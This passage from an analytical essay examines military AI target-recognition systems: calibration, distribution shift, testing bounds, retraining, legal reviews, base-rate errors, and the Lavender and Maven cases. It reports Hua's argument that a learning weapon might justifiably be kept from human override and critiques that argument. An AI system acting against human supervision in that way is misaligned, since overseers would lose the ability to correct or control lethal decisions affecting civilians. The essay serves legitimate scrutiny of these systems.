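Developers can try to repair calibration after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw outputs by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing the lorry's raw outputs by 2 lowers its top score from 0.77 to 0.57. The labels keep their ranking, but the lorry no longer passes a threshold of 0.7. In Lee and Kim's tests, temperature scaling lowered the worst network's ECE only from 0.183 to 0.169 and roughly doubled the best network's. The best network had made no mistakes on the validation images, so the method had no errors to base its correction on. Lee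 and Kim's more elaborate method cut the worst network's ECE to 0.085, which still leaves a gap of 8.5 points.

A threshold of 0.9 therefore means little unless someone has measured that network's calibration under similar conditions. Researchers often omit this measurement. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) reports results for a general-purpose radar model on twelve benchmarks, but lists calibration among the properties it addresses only indirectly.

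### High scores for wrong labels

An ordinary classifier has to put every object into one of the classes it was built with, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains. If an ambulance drives past the sensor in the example above, the network can only label it a military truck, a civilian truck or a bus.

The softmax formula makes this worse. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) points out that raising or lowering every raw output by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. Raw outputs of −4.0, −5.5 and −6.5 also produce 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. An image that fits all three labels poorly can therefore still receive a high score for the least bad match. The risk is greatest for things that look like a known class. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks often give such objects unjustifiably high confidence. In war, these could include a farm vehicle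 with the outline of a military one.

Awais and colleagues tested this by removing one type of ship from the training data and checking whether the networks gave ships of that type lower confidence scores. Their measure is 50 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent if every ship of the removed type scores lower than every ship of the other types. When they left tankers out of training on one collection of images, the best network reached 42.5 per cent, meaning it tended to give higher confidence scores to tankers than to the types of ship it was trained on.

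Some warning signals work better than the softmax score, such as the distance between an object's features and the average features of each known class. This reached 88 per cent for the same tankers, but only 48 per cent for tankers in the other collection, which is slightly worse than guessing. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) reports 90.5 per cent for a radar system trained on nine types of aircraft and then presented with three others. Results like these justify adding an "unknown" category to a target-recognition system, though the system may still fail to label the ambulance as unknown.

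An enemy can also cause errors deliberately, using camouflage, decoys or radar jamming. Small changes designed to fool a neural network can make it mislabel an image even though a person sees nothing wrong. *JointHRRP-Net* describes a system that still identified about 76 per cent of targets when noise and jamming were each ten times as strong as the target's signal. But the developers chose the types of jamming in that test, and an enemy might use others. A network's past error rate is a less reliable predictor of its performance against an opponent who is looking for its mistakes than of its performance in bad weather.

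### Performance in unfamiliar conditions

Even without enemy interference, a network can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in its training data and those in which it is used. Project Maven had this problem when it sent its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse drone video. Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw the project, said in remarks reproduced by Deep Blue Horizon (2017) that the real location had more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that had not appeared in some of the training videos. The algorithm still worked, but he considered the first five days of adjustment essential. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy after a week.

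By 2024 US forces were using Maven to find targets around the Red Sea, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. The models have changed since then, so these figures are out of date.

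At the same threshold, a detector can be far less reliable on images from a collection it did not train on. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested a widely used detector on several collections of thermal images of drones, with a threshold of 0.25. On one collection, 3 per cent of the detections were false when the detector had trained on images from that collection, and 76 per cent were false when it had trained on others. An operator who knew only the first figure would have trusted the detector too much.

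Buying a better network, the usual remedy, may not help much. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (Silva and Remer, 2026) compared four types of network on nearly 85,000 pictures of vehicles from Brazil. The conditions under which the pictures were taken affected the results more than the type of network did.

A single accuracy figure can hide the failure. Awais and colleagues trained a network on one collection of radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats and tested it on another. It was right 64.5 per cent of the time, but it recognised 99.8 per cent of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing boats. Cargo ships made up about 64.5 per cent of the test images, so calling every ship a cargo ship would have done equally well. For this reason the researchers prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates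 for each class. The network that did best on familiar images had a balanced accuracy of 73 per cent on one collection and 37 per cent on the other, where guessing would give 33 per cent.

In the most direct test on military vehicles, a group of European research institutes and arms companies ran eight families of publicly available detectors on new footage of people and vehicles, including tanks, in France and Norway (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*). They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of marked objects that are real with the share of real objects the detector finds. A perfect detector would score 100 per cent, and the best of these scored 29.3. On small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 per cent by a stricter version of the measure.

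Those detectors had learned from civilian images, so the results do not show how a purpose-built military system would perform. Some of the low scores were also harsh, because a box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a miss. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military recognition systems still need training on military images. Such images are scarce, and an armed force is least likely to have them for a place where it has not yet fought.

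### Doubt that more data can remove

Researchers commonly distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the thing to be predicted, and epistemic uncertainty as limited knowledge of how to predict it. More training examples can reduce epistemic uncertainty. If a network's training data includes no lorries covered in snow, developers can add some.

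Aleatoric uncertainty remains however many examples the network is trained on. One of the two ship collections has a resolution of about 20 metres, so a whole lorry would fit inside the smallest detail the radar can distinguish. No amount of training would enable a network to tell from such an image whether the lorry was military. Even a sharp photograph would not show this if an army and a haulage firm used the same model in the same colour. A different sensor, or an hour of watching where the lorry goes, might resolve the uncertainty.

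A softmax score of 0.5 may mean that the image is ambiguous or that the network has had too little relevant training, and the officer cannot tell which from the score alone. If the image is ambiguous, the officer should look for other evidence about the lorry. If the network has had too little relevant training, the officer should also distrust its scores for similar lorries, including the high ones.

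Developers can expose epistemic uncertainty by training several networks on the same data and checking whether they agree. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, who work mainly for US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 networks of the same design, with different random starting values, to recognise ten types of vehicle in simulated radar images. On new simulated images like those in training, the networks' accuracy ranged from 88 to 97 per cent. On real images taken from a much steeper angle, it ranged from 11 to 96 per cent. The second test used only 114 images and two types of vehicle, so the exact range is uncertain. Still, developers who had trained just one network and tested it only on images like those in training could not have known whether it would work on the real ones.

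Rainey and colleagues also tried an automatic warning that flags images unlike the training data, but it predicted mistakes poorly. One network correctly identified 98 per cent of a set of clean simulated images, yet the warning flagged two thirds of them as unfamiliar. Of the four networks they studied closely, the one with the most flags at the steep angle was the most accurate there. The warning was somewhat useful for real images at the usual angle, where all four networks were right less often on flagged images. An officer could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to look again, but the absence of a flag does not show that the label is right.

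Another technique, conformal prediction, gives a set of labels instead of a single one, for example "military truck or civilian truck". Developers choose how often the set must contain the correct label, say 95 per cent, and the method guarantees that rate on average. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as those used to set it up, so distribution shift undermines it too. A set with both labels at least shows the officer that the truck may be civilian, which a box marked "military truck" does not.

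### From a score to a legal decision

Even if the network is perfectly calibrated and the lorry has a 77 per cent chance of being military, the law does not settle whether that is enough to attack it. The rule that attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt does not specify a probability. Nor does Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I, which creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

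Michael Schmitt rejects a literal reading of the rule, which could forbid any attack that involved doubt, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary on the Pentagon's updated manual on the law of war. Under the manual, commanders should presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but they may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible steps to verify the target. Armed forces have used phrases such as "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty", but there is no agreed percentage for them. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, argue against a fixed threshold. In their view, the acceptable doubt depends on the circumstances, including the value of the target and the harm that a mistake would cause.

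A system with a threshold has to use some number, and that number implies how bad a wrong strike is compared with a missed target. Let *p* be the chance that the lorry is military, *B* the value of destroying it if it is, and *H* the harm of destroying it if it is civilian. An attack does more good than harm on average only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means that *p* must exceed *H* / (*B* + *H*). A threshold of 0.8 therefore implies that hitting a civilian lorry is four times as bad as letting a military one go, and a threshold of 0.9 implies that it is nine times as bad. The drone study's threshold of 0.25 is sensible for finding objects that somebody will then check, but as a rule for attack it would imply that a wrong strike is only a third as bad as a missed target.

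Whoever sets the threshold for an attack is therefore making a legal and moral choice, even an engineer who picked a default value to get good test results. Afina (2024) accordingly argues in *Combat Code Compliance* that the law of war should guide both the development and use of these systems.

The formula is also dangerous because it permits an attack on someone who is probably a civilian if the target's value makes *B* large enough. Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman ruled this out in 2016 by arguing that the presumption of civilian status must hold whenever most of the evidence supports it. That would require a minimum score of 0.5 for an attack, and they also wanted the officer to be fairly confident. Above that minimum, the right threshold depends on where the weapon is used. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers note in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous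 devices* that a weapon that is poor at telling military from civilian objects may still be lawful if it operates only underwater, where it would meet few civilians.

More basically, the label may not answer the legal question. A score for "truck" does not show whether a military lorry is carrying prisoners or a civilian one is carrying rockets. In the European test, Liezenga and colleagues had to merge tanks, cars and vans into one class, "vehicle", and they note that a human operator would still have to judge the threat. Finer labels would help with that, but they would not show who is in the vehicle or whether civilians are nearby. An officer who waits for a score of 0.99 will be more certain of the label but may know no more about whether the attack is lawful.

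Defenders of these systems can reply that explicit numbers are easier to audit than intuition. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, observes that software needs precise parameters where the law leaves commanders a wide margin of judgement, so armed forces that use AI have to spell out what they mean. Kwik and colleagues do this for proportionality by dividing the expected civilian harm by the military advantage and comparing the result with a fixed limit. A commander who felt "reasonably certain" may be unable to explain afterwards how certain that was, but investigators can look up a threshold of 0.7, ask who approved it and calculate what 0.9 would have changed.

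The reply is right about the part of the decision that the score covers. Armed forces should record and justify their thresholds, and few commanders' hunches have had a measured error rate. But to audit the scores, investigators would need the original image, the exact version of the network that scored it, and the correct answers, which they may lack. The harm and advantage in Kwik and colleagues' ratio would also be estimates, so a precise limit could seem more rigorous than it is.

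## What changes when a system keeps learning after it is tested

An error rate measured in testing applies to one version of a network and may not hold after an update. Writers on military AI use "adaptive" and "learning" for three different arrangements, and the worry about unpredictable weapons applies much more to some than to others.

### Fixed, retrained and self-updating models

A fixed model keeps the same parameters throughout its use, but it can look adaptive because new inputs produce new outputs. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final targets on their screens but, according to Just Security, the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio link and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. A fixed model can do all of this, and Just Security does not mention any learning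 in flight.

A retrained model changes between missions. Developers gather new examples, train the network further, test it and issue the result as a new version. For example, the 18th Airborne Corps revised Maven, a fielded system, in 90-day rounds. Armed forces may want to update their models much faster. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the attackers' sensors no longer recognise them. To keep up with such tricks, forces might have to update their weapons within hours.

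A self-updating model changes its own parameters while it is in use. After each action, it receives a signal of success or failure and adjusts itself to improve. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, considers future autonomous weapons that learn by such trial and error, but notes that deep learning at the time only helped human operators recognise targets. Afina questions whether armed forces want self-learning systems for targeting, given the stakes. Such systems still appear to lie in the future, but governments have begun to plan for them. A 2023 US declaration on military AI, which 57 states had endorsed by November 2024, includes measures for self-learning systems.

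Hua, following the ICRC, calls machine learning systems unpredictable "by definition" because they are constantly learning. That reason applies to models that keep updating themselves, whereas a fixed image classifier can behave unexpectedly on inputs that nobody tested.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that testers show a system a series of civilian vehicles and count a failure whenever it marks one as a target. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

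$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, testers can claim a rate below about 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,740 trials if one fails. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but testers cannot conclude that from these trials.

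The trials have to be independent. If 3,000 video frames come from 30 clips, and the network tends to get a whole clip right or wrong, the testers have something closer to 30 trials and a bound of about 10 per cent. Distribution shift matters because the trials also have to match the conditions of use. Suppose only 30 of 3,000 independent trials took place in snow. The bound is still 1 in 1,000 for that mixture of weather, but a force that moves to a snowy theatre can rely on only those 30 trials, so its bound is again about 10 per cent.

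### How an update weakens the evidence

The trials must also all involve the same system, and an update breaks that condition. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero. A force that issues a new version every 90 days would need about 33 new failure-free trials a day to keep supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. That may be possible on a test range. If the update has to go out within hours, testers will have to use recorded or simulated images, which may not include the enemy's latest methods of deception.

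Running the new version on the old test images is quick and worthwhile. But the images lose some of their value if developers also use them to choose between versions. If there are 20 candidate versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, any one of them has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The developers would then issue a version that looks better than it is. To avoid this, somebody has to keep back a set of images that the developers never see.

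A fix for one class can also make another class worse, because the same parameters help to score every object. In the tyre scenario, developers would probably add pictures of tanks covered in tyres and label them "tank". The network might learn the shape of the tank underneath, or it might learn that tyres are a sign of a tank. In the second case, a lorry taking old tyres to a dump would get a higher score than before. With invented figures for 500 disguised tanks and 500 civilian lorries with bulky loads, the result might look like this:

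| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks found, of 500 | 200 | 450 |
| Lorries wrongly marked, of 500 | 5 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 69.5% | 92.5% |

Overall accuracy rises by 23 points, but the danger to lorry drivers grows fivefold. If a test report gave only the accuracy, the update would look like an improvement.

### When past strikes become training labels

Retraining needs new labelled examples, and an armed force at war may be tempted to take them from its own records. If an officer approved a target and a strike followed, the file already contains an image and a label. But the approval shows only what the officer believed about the target, and that belief may have been wrong.

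Suppose a system nominates 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 are military and 100 civilian. Reviewers reject 20 of the civilian vehicles and approve the other 980 vehicles, including 80 civilian ones. Developers who treat approvals as correct answers will calculate the system's precision as 98 per cent, when it is really 90. They will also train the next version on 80 civilian vehicles labelled "military".

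The lorry in the earlier example had raw outputs of 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and a score of 0.77 for "military truck". Training moves each raw output in proportion to the gap between its score and the label. If the record says "military truck", a step equal to the full gap moves the outputs to about 3.23, 1.33 and 0.44, and the score rises to 0.83. If somebody had found out that the lorry was civilian and corrected the record, the same step would have lowered the score to 0.44. Real training changes the parameters, so it moves the outputs less directly, but in the same direction. With a threshold of 0.8, a system trained on the uncorrected record would identify similar lorries as targets when the earlier version would not have.

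Retraining a system on reviews of the vehicles it flagged does not correct the system's errors. Nobody reviews vehicles that score below the threshold, so they produce no labels, and the new training data consists largely of vehicles the old version had already flagged as suspicious. Errors may also go unnoticed after a strike, because wreckage may not reveal what a vehicle was carrying and staff may never reach the site. Armed forces rarely disclose where their labels come from, so it is hard to say how common this kind of retraining is.

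Hua sees faster feedback as an advantage because a learning weapon could use the results of each engagement to revise the wider plan, without the delays and misunderstandings of passing reports between levels of command. But during those delays, someone might discover that a lorry the weapon struck was civilian. To make the system less likely to reinforce its own errors, a force can record unverified strikes as "unknown" and have people who did not approve the strikes label a random sample of detections, including ones that nobody attacked.

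### Does a changed weapon need a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check the legality of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The UK government (2016) says its reviews assure soldiers, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* says that to give that assurance, reviewers must be able to foresee a system's effects in the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Reviewers of a self-updating weapon would therefore have to foresee what it will learn.

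The treaty does not specify when a changed weapon becomes a new one. Lawyers could not fully review a weapon after every parameter change, since a self-updating model's parameters might change thousands of times a day. But if no change made a weapon count as new, a state could get approval for a weapon that recognises radars and then retrain it to recognise people without another review. Afina argues for repeated reviews throughout a system's life, but doubts that one fixed interval would suit all systems, because some change quickly and others hardly at all.

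Article 36 may not cover decision-support software. Afina explains that "means of warfare" are usually defined as physical things and "methods" as ways of using weapons, so a program that only analyses intelligence may be neither. Afina would still require a legal review, arguing that commanders cannot take proper precautions with a system if they have only assumed it is reliable.

Enforcement is weak in any case. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), which shares its name with the provision, points out that no international body oversees the reviews and that states need not publish them. The ICRC recommends that states revisit a review when new evidence emerges after deployment. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute, warns that many problems will become apparent only after a failure has harmed people.

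US policy is more specific about changes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, states that after initial operational testing "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate" verification and validation, and test and evaluation, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive also requires legal reviews of intended modifications. An autonomous weapon that needed senior officials' approval needs it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A new way of disguising tanks could therefore require a new approval, even if the software has not changed.

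The clause works reasonably well for retrained models, although the word "appropriate" does not specify how many trials are needed. An update could also leave a safety feature intact but make the weapon worse at recognising lorries. The clause is hard to apply to a self-updating model. If each adjustment counts as a change to the system, testing would never end, but if adjustments count as normal operation, the clause would miss the changes that most need testing. The directive separately requires monitoring for changes in design or environment that call for more tests. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

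### Hua's argument from constant care

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, but Hua thinks that an unpredictable learning weapon could sometimes protect civilians better than one under close human control. Hua's argument starts from Article 57(1) of the Protocol, which requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. The legal scholar David Akerson argued that a force breaks this duty when it replaces human input with a machine, because it can no longer exercise the care it owes. Hua replies that the duty exists to spare civilians, so the question is whether human supervision reduces harm to them. If a weapon harms civilians less without supervision, the duty might even require a force to prevent people from overriding it.

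To show how this could happen, Hua imagines a weapon that plans a strike in which ten civilians would die. A supervisor switches to another target that looks safer because it resembles a familiar situation. In the printed example, fewer than ten civilians die at the second target, which would vindicate the supervisor. The argument works only if more than ten die. Hua compares the weapon to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found moves that experts would not have considered.

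Under Hua's proposal, a force could use such a weapon only if it was at least reasonably predictable that the weapon would comply with the law, a standard Hua takes from the lawyer Alan Schuller. Where feasible, developers would have to make compliance as likely as they can. They would also have to test the weapon with different operators, since some people trust a machine too much and others override it when it is right.

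The point about the purpose of the duty is a good one, because a rule that demanded human intervention even where it reliably led to more deaths would be hard to defend. But the comparison with Go is weak support for weapons that learn in use. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games because the rules were exact and every game had a clear winner. In war, a system may never receive feedback on whether the people it killed were civilians. DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo Zero, also trained it before the matches that measured its strength, so it is closer to a retrained model than to a weapon that learns in use. To show that compliance is reasonably predictable, a force needs test results that still apply to the weapon it launches, and these become harder to supply the more the weapon learns on its own.

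### Fixed versions and staged release

Defenders of adaptive systems reply that learning can be separated from use. Developers can let a model learn from new data on a separate computer while forces in the field keep a fixed version. Before the new version replaces it, testers run regression tests, which check that the new version still gets right what the old one did. Testers would need to set a limit for each class of object, so that better detection of tanks could not hide worse performance on lorries. The force can then release the new version in stages, first running it alongside the old one with no influence on strikes, then using it in one unit, then more widely, while keeping the old version ready in case of trouble. Running both versions side by side shows where they disagree, but someone still has to find out which is right.

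*The weapon that changes after you field it*, by the British barristers' group Pump Court Chambers, argues that version control, change logs and tests for each update would also make legal reviews quick, because reviewers could see exactly what had changed. A force also needs to control its suppliers. The White House memorandum calls for contracts or other measures that stop companies from materially modifying military AI systems "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

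Refusing updates can leave existing errors in place. If a fielded version wrongly marks 1 in 100 civilian vehicles and an update makes no errors in 600 trials, the update's error rate has an upper bound of about 1 in 200. The update is therefore very probably an improvement on those vehicles, even though nobody has shown that it meets a standard of 1 in 1,000. Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, the Pentagon directive requires evidence that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A commander may also be able to stop using the system for the affected targets until a tested fix arrives.

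These methods make retraining manageable when there is time for them. If an enemy changes disguise every day, a commander may have to choose between an old version with known weaknesses and a new one that has had little testing. With decision-support software, the force can use the new version and have people examine each target nomination more closely. People can't make that check after a fully autonomous weapon is launched, so its commander would depend on whatever tests could be run in the few hours before the update.

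## How small error rates produce many wrong targets

Even a carefully measured and current error rate can mislead an officer if it is the percentage of civilians examined that the system wrongly flags, because the officer sees only the people flagged. When a system searches a large population for a few combatants, a 1 per cent error rate can mean that a third of the people on the target list are civilians.

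### The base-rate calculation

Imagine a territory with 1,000,000 adults, 2 per cent of them combatants. A system scores everyone, finds 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians:

| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 9,800 | 27,800 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 970,200 | 972,200 |
| All adults | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system's precision, meaning the share of flagged people who are targets, is 18,000 divided by 27,800, or about 65 per cent. The list has so many wrong names because there are 49 civilians for every combatant. Overall accuracy does not reflect these errors well, as with the radar images of ships. The system is 98.8 per cent accurate, but a system that flagged nobody would still be 98 per cent accurate.

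If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of combatants the system finds and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

Finding every combatant would raise the list's precision only to 67 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate *f* tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, would raise precision to about 95 per cent, but the list would still include 980 civilians.

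Precision can also fall while the software stays the same. If only 0.5 per cent of the million adults were combatants, the original system would flag 4,500 of them along with 9,950 civilians, and its precision would be 31 per cent. A military campaign can cause this by killing fighters or driving them away, so a list that was mostly right in the first week may be mostly wrong months later.

Now suppose a lower threshold finds 95 per cent of the combatants but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians. The list now has 19,000 combatants and 19,600 civilians, so about half the people on it are combatants. But lowering the threshold added 1,000 combatants and 9,800 civilians, so fewer than one in ten of the people added is a combatant.

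A second check can prevent as many errors as better software if it relies on different evidence. If analysts reject nine out of ten of the original 9,800 civilians and keep all the combatants, 980 wrong names remain, the same number as after the tenfold improvement above. Analysts who look only at the data the system has already used will tend to repeat its mistakes.

### Strikes, bystanders and shared errors

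A wrong target leads to harm only if a strike follows, so the number of strikes matters as much as the error rate. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, quotes Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, as saying that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. If 1 in 100 targets were wrong, the analysts would produce a wrong target every two years and the system would produce one every day.

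Strikes also kill people whom nobody selected. If a force makes *N* strikes with precision *p*, each strike kills its intended target, and *k* bystanders die per strike on average, the expected number of civilian deaths is *N* × (1 − *p* + *k*). For 1,000 strikes and two bystanders per strike, the results are:

| Precision | Civilians killed as targets | Bystanders killed | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
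| 65% | 350 | 2,000 | 2,350 |
| 95% | 50 | 2,000 | 2,050 |

The better list cuts civilian deaths by only 13 per cent, because most of them result from the choice of weapon, place and time. In the table, the force replaces the 300 mistaken strikes with attacks on 300 other people. If it dropped those strikes without replacing them, the saving would be larger, because each would also have killed two bystanders.

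Commanders have to estimate *k* before they attack, and the estimate can be crude. An Israeli soldier told Dwoskin that his unit had assessed about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast and comparing the result with the district's usual population. If occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. At 25 per cent occupancy, a building that normally housed 40 people would have ten inside on average. The method also missed people whose phones were switched off and children without phones.

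Copies of one AI system share the same errors. Suppose 100 units each have an analyst with a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a certain farm vehicle for a rocket launcher. On average, five units make the mistake, and neighbouring units may notice that their reports disagree. If all 100 units instead use one model that has a 5 per cent chance of containing this flaw, the average is still five, but either no unit makes the mistake or all of them do. A second opinion from another unit then won't reveal the mistake. But developers who discover the flaw can fix it in every unit at once.

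### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli system Lavender is the best-known case of a target list drawn from a whole population. The first detailed account came from six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their account.

According to the officers, the army decided after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever their rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior ones. Lavender scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of the officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected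 and judged that it had identified about 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. Two said that the army allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The officers said the army often attacked junior targets at home with unguided bombs, because a home was easier to find and guided bombs were too expensive to use on unimportant people.

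Critics commonly multiply 37,000 by 10 per cent to get 3,700 wrong names. An article from the Lieber Institute, for example, concludes that Lavender may have misidentified "thousands of civilians". The multiplication is legitimate because the checkers drew their sample from people Lavender had already selected, so the 90 per cent is a precision and already reflects the base rate. Treating the other 10 per cent as a false-positive rate for the whole population would give more than 220,000 wrong names, several times the length of the list. If 3,700 of the names were wrong, Lavender wrongly flagged only about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's civilians.

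The figure of 3,700 is rough. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. The sample also measured precision at only one threshold, and one officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". The officer added that the system then sometimes brought up police officers and civil defence workers. The list of 37,000 dates from the system's peak, so its precision may have been well below 90 per cent.

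The estimated size of Hamas's armed wing supports the same conclusion. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which is based on the same testimony, gives a pre-war US and Israeli estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 members. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, which is more than the entire armed wing even if Lavender found every member. Members of Islamic Jihad may account for the difference, or the checkers may have counted people with looser ties to Hamas as correct results.

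The figure of 3,700 estimates how many people were misidentified, not how many were killed. The officers did not say how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, and some of those misidentified may have survived a strike or never been attacked. The figure also leaves out bystanders. Under the limit that people set, 15 civilians per junior militant, 100 strikes could kill up to 1,500 bystanders as well as about ten people whom Lavender had wrongly flagged. Actual deaths per strike may have been far below the limit, but it allowed much more harm than the classifier's errors alone could cause.

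The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) denied the account in a statement that the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It added that analysts must verify every target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

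Other evidence contradicts the point about prediction. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Three people familiar with the systems told Dwoskin that Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group.

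The claim about review times is less secure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect" in a footnote. It cites Dwoskin and attributes the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. Dwoskin found that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. But Dwoskin's sources also said that the army had cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one, that some soldiers attacked people with no confirmation at all, and that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

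The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) later reported a 20-second review for targets that the army considered urgent. The 20-second figure therefore probably applies only to some reviews. None of these accounts gives the share of strikes that followed a short review, which is needed to estimate how many mistakes the reviewers could have caught.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The Gaza testimony does not compare the war with a similar one fought without the software. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, has attempted such a comparison for Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines alleged US strikes in the two years before and after December 2017, when Project Maven's image recognition arrived at Baledogle, a base used by US special forces. The date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. Airwars produced the analysis with The Intercept,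 which published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

The first three rows below are the published figures, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The last row follows from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
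| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

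The rise in harm per strike, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), could be chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference at least that large would still appear more than a quarter of the time. Death tolls are even less stable, because a few strikes can account for most of the deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes such a case in Yemen.

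The more serious difficulty is that nobody outside the US military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven, because that is classified. The military may not know either. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated a US strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student in February 2024, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, although a senior official had said at the time that those strikes did use AI.

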